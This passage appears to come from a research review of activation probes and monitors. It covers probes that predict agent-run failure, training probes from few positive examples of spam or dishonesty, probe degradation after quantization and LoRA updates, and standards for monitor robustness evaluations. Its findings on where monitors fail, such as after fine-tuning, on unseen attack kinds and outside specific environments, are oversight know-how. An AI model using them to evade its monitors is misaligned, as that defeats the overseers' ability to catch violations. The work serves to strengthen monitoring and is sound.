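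*Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a cascade of probes that stops agent runs likely to fail. The cascade sets the thresholds for all the decisions in a run together, to preserve a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded. The share it preserved was within one standard deviation of the target in every configuration. Because the cascade predicts failure rather than attacks, this result shows only that thresholds can be calibrated for whole runs.

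A text monitor can also be trained on agent logs. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports that a monitor trained this way predicted failures better than a prompted judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also needed one model call per step. Such a monitor would be a stronger baseline for evaluating a probe than a judge given a short instruction.

### Training with only a few attacks

Developers may have very few confirmed examples of the behaviour they want to detect. Google, for instance, had only 41 multi-turn attacks for training its Gemini probe. Harmless examples are usually plentiful, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether using many of them helps.

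Probes were trained to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from between one and ten positive examples. One version used the same number of negative examples, and the other used 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. To stop the larger class from dominating, positive examples were given more weight in training the linear and SAE probes. With five spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email would count 350 times as much as an ordinary one.

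The extra negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of about 0.05 on both tasks. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose by nine percentage points for spam and three for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC hardly changed.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam emails. Doubling the number of positive examples with these emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Increasing the number 10 or 20 times made the probes worse on average, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated emails.

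Extra negative examples did not clearly help on data from a new source. When tested on spam text messages, the probes trained on one to ten spam emails gained 0.01 in AUROC from the extra negatives but lost three points of recall. The spam email test was also easier than real monitoring, because it included only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. A prompted judge using the same model and question would therefore have scored 100%. The results suggest that developers should use all their harmless examples, but not that ten known attacks are enough to recognise an unfamiliar one.

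### Probes after a model update

A probe is trained on activations from one version of a model, and later changes to the model can alter its activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied them unchanged to modified versions of those models. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal data and prompts that a model should refuse.

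Some modifications used quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The table shows how often the probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 and how often it ended below 0.70.

| Update | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
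| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the updates, 57% of the personal-data probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 36% of the probes for harmful prompts and 8% of those for refusal. Two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning taught the model to remove personal data from text, which may partly explain why the personal-data probes were affected most. For the harmful-prompt probes, median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

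The activations usually still contained the information. In one check, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. An operator runs the old and new models on the same texts and fits a map A that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The operator then applies the old probe h to A · φ′(x), where φ′(x) is the updated model's activation for text x.

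This repaired all 111 probes that needed it in a set of 216 tests. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the detailed results exceed it. The personal-data probes, for example, returned to their original level of about 0.86. These AUROC results do not show whether the old threshold still gives the intended false positive rate.

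Developers should therefore retest the probe after fine-tuning, though they may not need to retrain it. Duan tested only two fairly small models, so larger ones may behave differently. A company that uses a separate sidecar model, as Rakuten does, can update the main model without this problem as long as it leaves the sidecar unchanged.

### What a robustness test should report

Li and colleagues propose that if a probe has a high AUROC but cannot distinguish a malicious banner from gibberish, researchers may claim that it separates clean pages from this kind of altered page, but not that it detects malicious content. A test should therefore include harmless items that match the attacks in everything except meaning, and a simple baseline that uses only properties such as length.

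An evaluation of a monitor should report the result for each dataset left out of training, since an average can hide a complete failure on one. It should also test on whole kinds of attack that were left out. Researchers need to choose the monitor's layer, design and threshold without using the left-out data. Any comparison with a text classifier should use the same training examples and false positive rate.

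Researchers evaluating a monitor for agents have to define what counts as one alarm and state how many independent harmless tasks they used to set the threshold. They should then report false alarms and catches on new tasks, with error bars that treat each task, not each step, as one observation. They should also report results separately for each environment. In AgentDojo, every catch at the 5% target came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, so the test showed no protection in the other environments.

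An activation monitor can miss violations caused by some inputs or by further training of the monitored model. Fomin notes that held-out datasets do not measure this, so the report should separately describe any attempts to defeat the monitor and the effort they took, as Anthropic did by reporting its red-teaming hours. It should also name the exact version of the monitored model and include a new test of the monitor after each fine-tuning.

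Gao applied similar requirements to the monitors in all four of the study's settings, and no monitor qualified as a valid alarm. For high-stakes messages and refusals, the evidence supported only the claim that activations improved on the comparison text monitor, and for the two agent benchmarks, only that activations contained relevant information.
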